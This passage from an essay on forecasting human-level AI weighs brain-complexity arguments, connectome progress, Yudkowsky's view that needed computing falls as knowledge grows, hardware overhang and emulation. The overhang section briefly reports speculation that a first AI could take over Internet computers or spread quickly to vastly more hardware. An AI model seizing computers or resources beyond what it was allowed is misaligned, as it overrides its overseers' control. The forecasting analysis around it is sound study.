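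Allen and Greaves also thought that this understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find. In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they explain that studying a natural system more deeply requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They add that major breakthroughs do not arrive when people predict them.

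Novella had described a similar effect a year earlier. He supposed, for illustration, that each 1% improvement in understanding is ten times as hard as the one before. If scientists' tools double in power every year, each further 1% then takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 years. Understanding therefore grows linearly even though the tools improve exponentially, and the last 50% takes about 166 years. If each step is only twice as hard as the one before, the last 50% takes 50 years. If the steps never get harder, exponentially improving tools complete them quickly. Novella put the sequencing of the human genome in this last group, because the final tenth was no harder than the first.

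His example of a field with diminishing returns was speech recognition, whose accuracy had been improving only slowly. It soon became a poor example, because neural networks brought large gains during the 2010s. Progress in a field can be slow until researchers change their methods, so a few slow years are weak evidence that it will stay slow.

Nobody in the dispute had measured how quickly the brain was becoming harder to understand. Myers complained that Kurzweil had given no starting value for his exponential growth, and wrote that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but will not be a million dollars in 20 years.

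AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. They argued that software for human-level AI would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045.

They argued that understanding the brain by then would require brain science to speed up enormously, and that its history was one of irregular surprises, such as long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after heavy use, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Duplicating a brain would take both a good scan and knowledge of how every part behaves. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts, they gave the example of a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without knowing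 how the parts work together. They thought building an equivalent from scratch was equally remote, since AI research was far from the goal, showed no exponential improvement, and faced the same complexity brake.

AI Impacts found much the same gap in the article as in Kurzweil's book, since it gives no comparable measures of the rate of progress and the distance left to go. The case against building from scratch also assumes that people must understand cognition before they can produce it. Even McCarthy had not thought this necessary for a system that learned or evolved.

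Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and did not address the arguments in his 2005 book. They had written that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and he replied by comparing it to thermodynamics, in which each molecule of a gas moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. The comparison suits price-performance, which reflects the work of many engineers, but it fits the understanding of the brain less well, because a few important ideas can matter more there than the average of many small advances.

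Kurzweil used the genome argument against Allen and Greaves's point about variation. If every neural circuit had its own design, the design of the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He also said they had misread his plan, which was to learn how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, and then use the resulting methods in AI, rather than to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. This answers the bird example, but it also makes his forecast depend on scientific understanding, which Allen and Greaves expected to come slowly.

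Kurzweil added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. In 2006 he had written that reverse engineering the brain had not been a major source of algorithms until very recently. In a letter to *Commentary*, he mentioned translation systems that did about as well as professional translators, although nobody on the team that made them spoke any Arabic. These examples weaken both Allen and Greaves's claim that understanding must come first and Kurzweil's own reason for tying the arrival of the software to the progress of brain science.

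In the same letter, Kurzweil answered a critic who had said that better scanning had not vastly increased knowledge of the brain. He thought this claim was inconsistent with the doubling he saw every year. But scanner resolution and data volume can double every year while the number of brain regions that anyone can explain hardly changes.

### McDermott and Goertzel on copying the brain

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had raised a related objection in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2006). He argued that even a very detailed picture of the inside of a brain would not show researchers which details were important. For example, a scan might show every microtubule in every neuron without settling the dispute over whether a program has to include them.

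Researchers can test whether a detail matters by leaving it out of a model and checking whether the model still works, but only if they know what the model should do. They largely know this for the retina and for the auditory regions Watts modeled. Novella thought the parts of the brain that handle abstract thought and planning were very different. He wrote that scientists had no idea how a pattern of connections represents a particular word and links it to its sound, spelling and meaning, so he considered it "utter folly" to predict how long the problem would take to solve.

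The AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered McDermott in the same journal a year later, in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). McDermott had also argued against a singularity caused by AI that repeatedly improves itself, and Goertzel found those arguments inadequate. Goertzel thought Kurzweil's scenario, in which human-level AI first arrives through emulation of the human brain, was plausible, but he also described another in which the first such systems are not humanlike and operate in virtual worlds. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to Goertzel's alternative, since they are not copies of the brain, although they learned mostly from text.

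### Reverse engineering the brain by 2026

In 2006, Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. They have not come close, although they have made impressive progress in mapping much smaller brains.

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and all the connections between them. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus and Google published one for a male fruit fly, the second complete connectome of the species, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. The new map covers more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*.

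Gerry Rubin, one of the project's leaders, recalled arriving as a student in 1971 at a laboratory that had bought a giant computer to map the roughly 300 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*. After about two years the researchers found the computer far too weak, so they printed photographs and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers. They published the worm's connectome in 1986. Going from the worm's 300 neurons to the fly's 166,000 took 40 years, which is about nine doublings, or one every four and a half years. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's nervous system, so at that pace its connectome would take about another 85 years.

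Brain mapping may be about to speed up. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which estimated that mapping a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the computer's tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. According to the essay, the work may now be possible in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size and photograph it with light microscopes, label neurons in distinct colours, and leave much of the correction to an AI program called PATHFINDER. If the new estimate is right, the expected cost has fallen by a factor of at least 70 in a few years. This supports Kurzweil's view that tools for studying the brain can improve very fast, though nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at that price.

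A connectome mostly records the shapes and connections of cells. It leaves out many of their electrical properties and the changing effects of their chemical signals, so it is not a working model. Researchers had the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for decades but could not reproduce its behaviour from the wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and emulating it as separate tasks.

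Within days of the fly map's release, a developer named Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of the network to the video game *Doom*. The program sent brightness and colour from the screen to the simulated visual neurons and converted the resulting activity into commands to move, turn and shoot. But Wormuth chose which cells controlled which commands, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a fly controls its own body.

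The largest simulations have a similar limitation. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, and several Japanese institutions presented a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that it ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform more than 4 × 10^17 operations per second. That is 40 times Kurzweil's figure for imitating a whole human brain, but the model has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Its makers want to use it to study epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and brain waves. They did not design it to perform tasks that a mouse can do.

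Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* describes the field in terms close to Allen and Greaves's, saying that as the map of the brain grows, so does the evidence that understanding the brain requires much more than mapping it. The Asimov Press essay is more hopeful but still predicts that the first human brain emulation will take decades.

### What AI took from the brain

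AI has borrowed important ideas from neuroscience. The most basic is that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists several others. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, are modelled on the visual cortex. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, resembles the way synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has roots in the study of brains and behaviour.

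These borrowings are mostly broad principles, and they did not require the detailed scans Kurzweil was counting on. The artificial neuron goes back to a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. The model was useful to engineers, although the science historian Matthew Cobb, quoted by Quanta Magazine (2025), calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

Some of the most important methods owe little to the brain. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The survey *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) considers this kind of learning biologically implausible and notes that nobody knows the precise rule by which real synapses change. About a decade ago, researchers working on language favoured recurrent networks, which process words one at a time and are loosely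 modelled on biology. They then switched to the transformer, a 2017 design that lets a computer process the words of a training text in parallel. The Transmitter cites this as a case where AI moved away from neuroscience and improved as a result.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a large language model stops learning when its training ends, whereas people keep learning and consolidate their memories during sleep. They describe neuroscience and AI as only loosely connected. They have some reason to stress the gap because they want closer ties between the fields, but *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) also warns that the story of AI as applied brain science is appealing but partial.

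In brain mapping, most of the recent help has gone from AI to neuroscience. To build the fly connectome, Google's researchers used one AI model to fill the small gaps between slices of tissue and another to follow each neuron from slice to slice. Experts at Janelia then checked the result and corrected the errors.

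## Why the computing power needed depends on what designers know

Allen and Greaves thought that people's poor understanding of intelligence would delay human-level AI for a very long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, agrees that the date depends on what people know, but he doesn't conclude that AI is far off. He argues that the better people understand intelligence, the less computing power they need to build a mind, and that people who understand it badly could still build one on a very fast computer. If so, matching the brain's speed has no special importance, and human-level AI may arrive before or after the crossing date.

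Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the argument as a series of mostly imaginary conversations with Moravec and other forecasters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing a 2020 report that based its forecast partly on the brain and on evolution, but he thought Moravec had made nearly the same mistake in 1988.

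### Available computing, knowledge and required computing

According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Let H(t) be the computing available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the computing that designers with knowledge K would need. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year in which

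H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Moravec and Kurzweil had a graph of available computing power, but nobody has a graph of designers' knowledge, because knowledge has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky thought that people knew almost nothing about how much computing power AI would require. He was sure only that the requirement falls over time, since knowledge accumulates. Someone who predicts that AI will arrive when hardware matches the brain's estimated computing power is assuming that the requirement stays fixed at that estimate.

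A hypothetical example shows how much the computing requirement affects the wait. Suppose available computing power starts at 10^12 operations per second and doubles every 1.5 years. If designers need 10^14 operations per second, computing power must grow a hundredfold, which is 6.6 doublings and takes about 10 years. If they need 10^20, it must grow by a factor of 10^8, which is 26.6 doublings and takes about 40 years. If better methods also halve the requirement every two years, the gap closes by 1/1.5 + 1/2 = 1.17 doublings a year, and the waits fall to about 6 and 23 years.

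| Requirement at the start | Wait if methods stay the same | Wait if better methods halve it every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10^20 | 40 years | 23 years |

All four forecasts use the same hardware trend. A forecaster could know that trend perfectly and still be wrong by decades. Even a forecaster who knew how fast the computing power needed was falling could not predict a date without a starting value, and Kurzweil's forecast of brain science also lacked one.

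For some problems, such as finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number (factoring), people can measure how far knowledge has cut the computing power needed. Wood (2008), in *Anticipating the singularity*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of a calculation by Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave. IBM's 2007 supercomputer Blue Gene/L would take ten years to factor a 75-digit number with the methods of 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would take three years with the methods of 2007. The supercomputer was several hundred million times as fast, so the newer methods must have cut the work by a factor of more than a billion, which is roughly a halving every year.

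Factoring shows that better methods can matter as much as better hardware. It doesn't show how fast the computing power needed for AI is falling, because factoring is an exactly defined problem and AI is not. Even in factoring, the gain depends on the task, since newer methods save more work on longer numbers.

If designers know too little, no realistic amount of computing would be enough. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements back into questions, could compete at any scale with GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. They could not, because ELIZA follows a short list of rules, and extra computing would not improve its replies. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method improves with more computing only up to a point, and that new methods help largely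 by raising that point. McCarthy had made a similar claim about the ideas of 1976.

### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky argues that predicting when AI will arrive from the brain's computing power is as absurd as predicting it from the brain's energy use, because an AI will use both in very different ways from a brain. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Dating AI by when engineers could supply that much power would put its arrival in the 1880s, when power stations could do so. In his view, people take the computing comparison more seriously only because they don't know how brains or future AIs turn operations into thought, whereas they know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the energy comparison is useless.

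The analogy is unfair to Moravec in one respect, because the electrical power a machine uses is a poor guide to what it can do. The early computer ENIAC used about 150,000 watts, 7,500 times as much as a brain, and did only a few thousand additions a second. Operations per second are a better guide, and Moravec based his 1,000 MIPS for the retina on actual vision programs. So his figure is an estimate of R for that one job, given what programmers knew at the time.

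Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against Moravec's next step, scaling this figure up to the whole brain. In 1998 nobody had a program that planned or understood language as people do, so Moravec could not count the instructions those abilities require.

### Reasons to think a mind needs less computing than a brain

Yudkowsky is confident that people who really knew what they were doing could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. One reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain can take no more than about 100 steps in a row in the time it needs to recognise something. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of operations at once. A fast processor can do a thousand simultaneous operations one after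 another, but a thousand slow processors can't always match a fast one, because some steps need the results of earlier steps.

Suppose a machine has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. If it has time for only one step, it must check every entry at once. If it can take 20 steps in a row, it needs only about 20 comparisons, because it can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat.

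Yudkowsky also argues that exact components can imitate noisy ones more efficiently than the reverse. For example, adding two 16-bit numbers precisely would take more synapses than transistors. Finally, he thinks evolution is unlikely to have found a very efficient design for something as recent as human intelligence. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells, is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. By contrast, he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the laws of physics allow at its temperature.

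Yudkowsky had earlier suspected that a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly comparable to a human one. He wrote this in a 2008 comment, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and admitted that there were "no real numbers behind it". A 1996 desktop did about 10^8 operations per second, a millionth of Moravec's 1998 brain estimate. Yudkowsky's suspicion is close to McCarthy's belief that old computers were fast enough.

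These arguments make it likely that the brain is not the most efficient design possible, but they don't show how much computing power designers could save. The list of names has a shortcut because it is in alphabetical order. But finding edges in an image means doing the same small calculation at a million points, and doing them one after another doesn't reduce the number of calculations. AI developers have so far made little use of the advantages that Yudkowsky describes. They instead run neural networks on highly parallel processors, often with low-precision numbers.

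The energy figure is the weakest evidence because it measures the energy used for each operation, and a mind might still need every one of those operations. Yudkowsky himself uses the 20-watt argument to warn against estimating computing needs from energy use.

Even if he is right, his claim is about the least computing power that ideal designers could manage with. A forecast must be based on the amount that real designers will need, which may stay above the brain estimate for decades before falling below it.

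### How far behind evolution engineers might be

Yudkowsky also states the best reply to his argument. Moravec, he wrote, could have said that engineers are "not that incompetent compared to biology" and will probably need no more than one or two orders of magnitude of extra computing. Yudkowsky thought it would be unfair to assume Moravec could only say that intelligence appears by magic once a computer is big enough. In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec argues that evolution has no foresight, so if it could produce a human mind with 10^13 operations per second, people with that much computing should be able to work out how to use it.

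If this is right, a forecaster doesn't need to graph the growth of designers' knowledge. A hundredfold excess is 6.6 doublings, so human-level AI would arrive no more than about 10 years after the crossing date if computing doubles every 1.5 years, or about 20 years if it doubles every three years, as it has recently.

Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning should apply to simpler animals. If engineers were nearly as good as evolution, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to matching the vision and agility of spiders. This is a good test because it doesn't require waiting for human-level AI. Moravec described a later example in 2004, a company whose vehicles steered themselves by sight using about a billion operations a second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy. The vehicles matched a guppy's ability to find its way around, but not its ability to feed, escape from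 predators and find a mate.

The history of large computers also seems to count against this reply. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^15 operations per second in 2008, a hundred times Moravec's 1988 brain estimate, but human-level AI did not arrive in the following decade. A defender could say that the estimate was too low, or that AI researchers could not get time on such machines. Moravec was also counting on cheap computers, and $1,000 still does not buy 10^15 operations per second at 32-bit precision, so the reply may yet be right for cheap machines.

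Another character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* falls back on a wider range, saying that AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers do only 10^7 operations per second and likely to exist by the time they do 10^19. Yudkowsky replies that the true figure could fall inside such a wide range by coincidence. The range covers 40 doublings, or 60 years at one doubling every 1.5 years, so it is of little use for planning even if it is correct.

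### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* begins with an imaginary Moravec announcing in 1988 that human-level AI will arrive in about 2010. Several readers objected that the real Moravec had dated only the hardware to 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable and probably mistaken. He traced it to the sentence in Moravec's book that gives the dates when a supercomputer and a personal computer would have enough power for a humanlike machine. Based on the surrounding text, he thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

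The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec had said only that $1,000 would buy human-level computing in the 2020s, and did not commit to how long it would take to turn that hardware into a powerful AI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's 1988 book and found that it predicted human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years. Moravec also seemed to predict that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, but Kokotajlo found nothing earlier or more precise.

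They were right about 2010, since Moravec had given up on a supercomputer for AI before he wrote the book. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998 after watching ten years pass, but Moravec had changed his mind about the supercomputer before then.

However, Moravec had forecast AI as well as hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to equal people within forty years, both in reasoning and in perceiving and acting on the world. That gave the forecast until about 2028, so in 2021 it was too early to call it a failure.

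The correction removes Yudkowsky's main historical example, but it doesn't fix the problem he found in Moravec's method. Moravec bases his date for AI on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the trend in the price of computing, and neither shows how much computing power designers will need in 2028.

Yudkowsky went too far in the other direction when he treated the hardware trend as nearly irrelevant. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, replied in the comments on the essay that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that a forecast based on inputs should give computing "pride of place". Like Moravec, he thought that faster computers also lead to better methods. If so, K depends partly on H, and the hardware trend is also evidence of how quickly the computing power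 needed is falling.

Kosoy objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps making discoveries, so slow growth in their number does not mean slow growth in knowledge. She also reasoned that if good methods always appeared soon after the hardware for them, the brain estimate would be an upper limit on the computing power engineers need, and AI should arrive by the crossing date or soon after it. But by her estimate hardware had already passed Moravec's threshold, and there was still no human-level AI.

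The hardware trend is therefore useful evidence about the pace of progress, but Yudkowsky's criticism rules out using the brain estimate to predict the year in which that progress reaches human level.

### Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast and Kurzweil's graph

Yudkowsky had once used Moravec's method. In a 2008 post reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he recalled talking about Moore's Law and the date of human-equivalent hardware, until he realised that "how much hardware you needed depended on how smart you were". In 1999, as a teenager, he had written that the most realistic date for "seed AI transcendence" was 2020. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than people and improves its own design until it surpasses them.

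Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He described this as the probable deadline for finishing before other people developed destructive nanotechnology, not as the most likely date. He expected AI to require a huge amount of original programming and design, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The neural networks of 2026 are closer to the approach he rejected.

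No seed AI surpassed people in 2020, and Yudkowsky counts his forecast among the failures of the method. But he objects to people who make a mistake when young and then argue that nobody else could do better. His mistake shows that someone thinking hard about software could still get the date wrong, but it doesn't prove that nobody can predict when AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky also objected to Kurzweil's graph, which continues for decades after the point where $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain. At a talk in about 2004, he asked Kurzweil why Moore's Law should continue at the same rate after that point. If AIs thought thousands of times faster than people, they could do thousands of years' worth of chip research in one calendar year. Kurzweil answered that Moore's Law would continue at the same rate because of this faster research.

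This answer makes sense if each improvement in chips takes more research than the last, since faster research could then make up for the growing difficulty. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly for the curve to continue unchanged, and Kurzweil gave no reason in his reply to expect that. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains, all running at the same speed, did the thinking behind the entire record of Moore's Law. He expected faster engineers to make faster progress but refused to say how much faster. That was wise, since building a chip factory takes time however fast its designers think.

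The objection hardly affects Kurzweil's date for matching a single brain, since on his assumptions people do most of the research until then. But it does undermine his dates in the 2040s, because he gets them by extending a trend that people produced into a period when he expects machines to do the research.

### Hardware overhang

The same model helps explain how suddenly AI might change the world. If the right software arrives late, developers may already have far more computing power than they need to run it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in its title for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed.

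In the earlier example, suppose that human-level AI needs 10^14 operations per second once people have a certain idea, and is out of reach without it. If somebody has the idea in year 10, the available computing can run one AI. If nobody has it until year 30, the available computing will have grown to about 10^18 operations per second, enough for 10,000 AIs or for fewer that think faster. Salamon (2011), of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, wrote that if software is the obstacle, the first AIs may be able to think far faster than humans.

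AIs might also acquire more hardware. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who thought the first AI would find "an Internet worth of computers to take over". Yudkowsky had described the same possibility in 2008, as well as the legal option of renting more machines. He noted that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

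Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what follows if critics are right that software is the obstacle. They began with a version of Moravec's argument that allows two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their talk on the subject. He reported that faster hardware had helped AI in many fields, but better software often seemed to produce bigger jumps. A billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 and a twentyfold increase in the number of computer scientists had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent.

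Sandberg suggested that some research has to happen in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If such work holds AI back, the software may arrive long after the hardware. The result could be a very rapid intelligence explosion, in which AIs do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. If the software comes early, the first AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, so they will not be able to run many copies, and the supply of new hardware will at first limit progress.

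Sandberg therefore found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. He thought a late one would be more dangerous, since societies would be unprepared and developers would have a strong incentive to neglect safety in order to be first. One response was to slow Moore's Law, but he doubted anyone would want to. Another was to speed up work on brain emulation, which needs a lot of computing and so might arrive without much hardware to spare. But if neuroscience progressed slowly, emulation would create an overhang too.

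But a late singularity can be smooth if knowledge grows in small steps. Suppose the requirement starts at 10^20 and halves every two years, as in the second row of the table. AI then arrives after 23 years, when the requirement and the available computing are both about 4 × 10^16. There is no spare computing, no matter how long AI took to arrive. An overhang occurs only if a discovery greatly cuts the requirement all at once or people delay using what they already know.

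Hanson gave a reason to expect small steps. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext. He hoped better tools would help the team build still better ones, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few important ones. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky would put it above 10%.

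Developers can also prevent an overhang by always using all the computing power they can get. The makers of large neural networks come close, since they can usually get better results by training a bigger network on more data. But when training ends, the same machines can run copies of the trained network. If a human-level AI needed 10^15 operations per second, xAI's 2024 cluster, at about 10^20, could in principle run 100,000 of them. Limits on memory and efficiency would reduce the number, but developers could still go quickly from no human-level AIs to a great many.

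Better methods could increase the number further. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that after AIs take over AI research, efficiency could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before reaching its limits. Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, at which bigger machines and better methods together multiply the effective computing used for training by about ten each year. The top of the range is ten billion times the bottom, so forecasters still know very little about how far knowledge can reduce the need for computing.

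## Machine learning and other ways to build what is not understood

If Yudkowsky is right that designers with poor understanding need more computing, people with enough computing could build a mind they can't explain. Allen and Greaves expected that smarter software would first require a science of cognition. There are at least three ways to use computing in place of that science: simulating evolution, copying a brain, and training a program on data. Each still requires knowledge of some kind, and so far only training has produced machines that do a wide range of human mental work.

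### Simulated evolution

An evolutionary program starts with a population of random designs and scores each one with a test in a simulated environment. The computer copies the best designs with small changes, tests the copies, and repeats. This produces a design that scores well but may be as hard to understand as a genome. The programmer doesn't have to know how intelligence works, but must write a test that rewards it and choose components from which it can evolve.

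Moravec counted at most 10^18 survival experiments in the history of natural intelligence, but he did not count the cost of simulating one. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the test is usually the expensive part, because scoring a creature probably means simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks. They therefore counted neurons instead of creatures. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the total to simulate is at most about

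10^25 neurons × 10^9 years × 3 × 10^7 seconds per year = 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds.

The crudest models they considered, which treat many neurons as one unit, need as little as one operation per neuron per second. Evolution would then take 3 × 10^41 operations. With a simple model of each neuron, at 1,000 operations per second, it would take 3 × 10^44, and with the most detailed models about 3 × 10^51. The xAI cluster described earlier, at 10^20 operations per second, would need 100 trillion years for the cheapest version. (Shulman and Bostrom put the speed needed to finish in one year at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. Their inputs give the upper figure, but the lower one should be about 10^34.)

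Engineers could need less computation than evolution did, because much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no good way to tell which, so their estimate can't be used to predict a date. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would leave 3 × 10^36 operations, which is still far out of reach. A reduction of 25 would leave 3 × 10^16, which a $1,000 graphics card can do in about ten minutes.

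The calculation also assumes that one rerun of Earth's history would be enough. If intelligence arises on only one in a million planets with life, a programmer should expect to need about a million reruns. We can't judge the odds from our own case, because every species that asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

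The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, which Moravec cited, and in crows is better evidence, because people could exist even if those animals were stupid. In a set of slides, Shulman describes two ways in which human intelligence could still be a fluke. The last step, from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow to that of a person, may be very unlikely. Or the common ancestor of all these animals may by chance have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and octopuses, crows and people all inherited it.

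Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist, which strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the main alternatives, the evidence rules out many ways intelligence might be hard to evolve, but not all of them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible. This support is weaker than Moravec thought, and it doesn't show that an evolutionary search would take a practical amount of computing.

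### Whole brain emulation

Emulation starts with a particular brain. A scanner records its structure, software turns the images into a list of cells and connections with their properties, and a computer applies rules for how each part changes over time. If this works, the program behaves as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that it is enough to know how a piece of cortex is organised and how its parts respond to signals, without knowing why it is organised that way.

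Lincoln Cannon used this point against Allen within days of the *Technology Review* article, writing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) that people need only scan and model their brains, not understand them. Allen and Greaves had said that a structural scan wouldn't show how the parts behave, and Cannon suggested that functional magnetic resonance imaging might fill the gap. But that method tracks blood flow in blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons, so it can't show how single cells behave. Emulation requires detailed knowledge of the brain's parts instead of an understanding of the whole, and that knowledge is also hard to get.

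Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs, and the computing power required depends almost entirely on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that power for a series of levels of detail, including these five.

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Operations per second | When $1 million buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
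| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Proteins and other chemicals | 10^19 quantities | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

The earlier date in each row assumes that price-performance improves tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later date assumes 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. The earlier dates were too optimistic. In 2025, $1 million bought about a thousand RTX 5080 cards, with a combined speed of about 5.6 × 10^16 operations per second at 32-bit precision. That is about one eighteenth of the speed the table lists for spiking neurons, for which the earlier date was 2019.

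So far, however, computing power has not been the main obstacle to brain emulation. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought existing computers could simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, and they saw nothing to prevent an attempt. Yet for decades researchers could not emulate even the worm *C. elegans*, because its wiring diagram did not show how the parts behave.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later simulated many possible histories of brain emulation, varying the progress of scanning, neuroscience, funding and computing. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. A coarse model of the brain was usually enough in the simulations where emulation came early, while computing was more often the obstacle in those where it came late.

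### Learning from data

Machine learning starts with examples, a network design and a measure of error. Gradient descent is the rule by which the computer adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight).

Suppose a network has a single weight w and multiplies its input by it. The training example has input 2 and correct output 6, and the error is the square of the difference between the network's output and the correct one. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. At this point the error changes at a rate of −16 per unit of w, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1. Further steps bring the weight towards 3, although nobody programmed that value into the computer.

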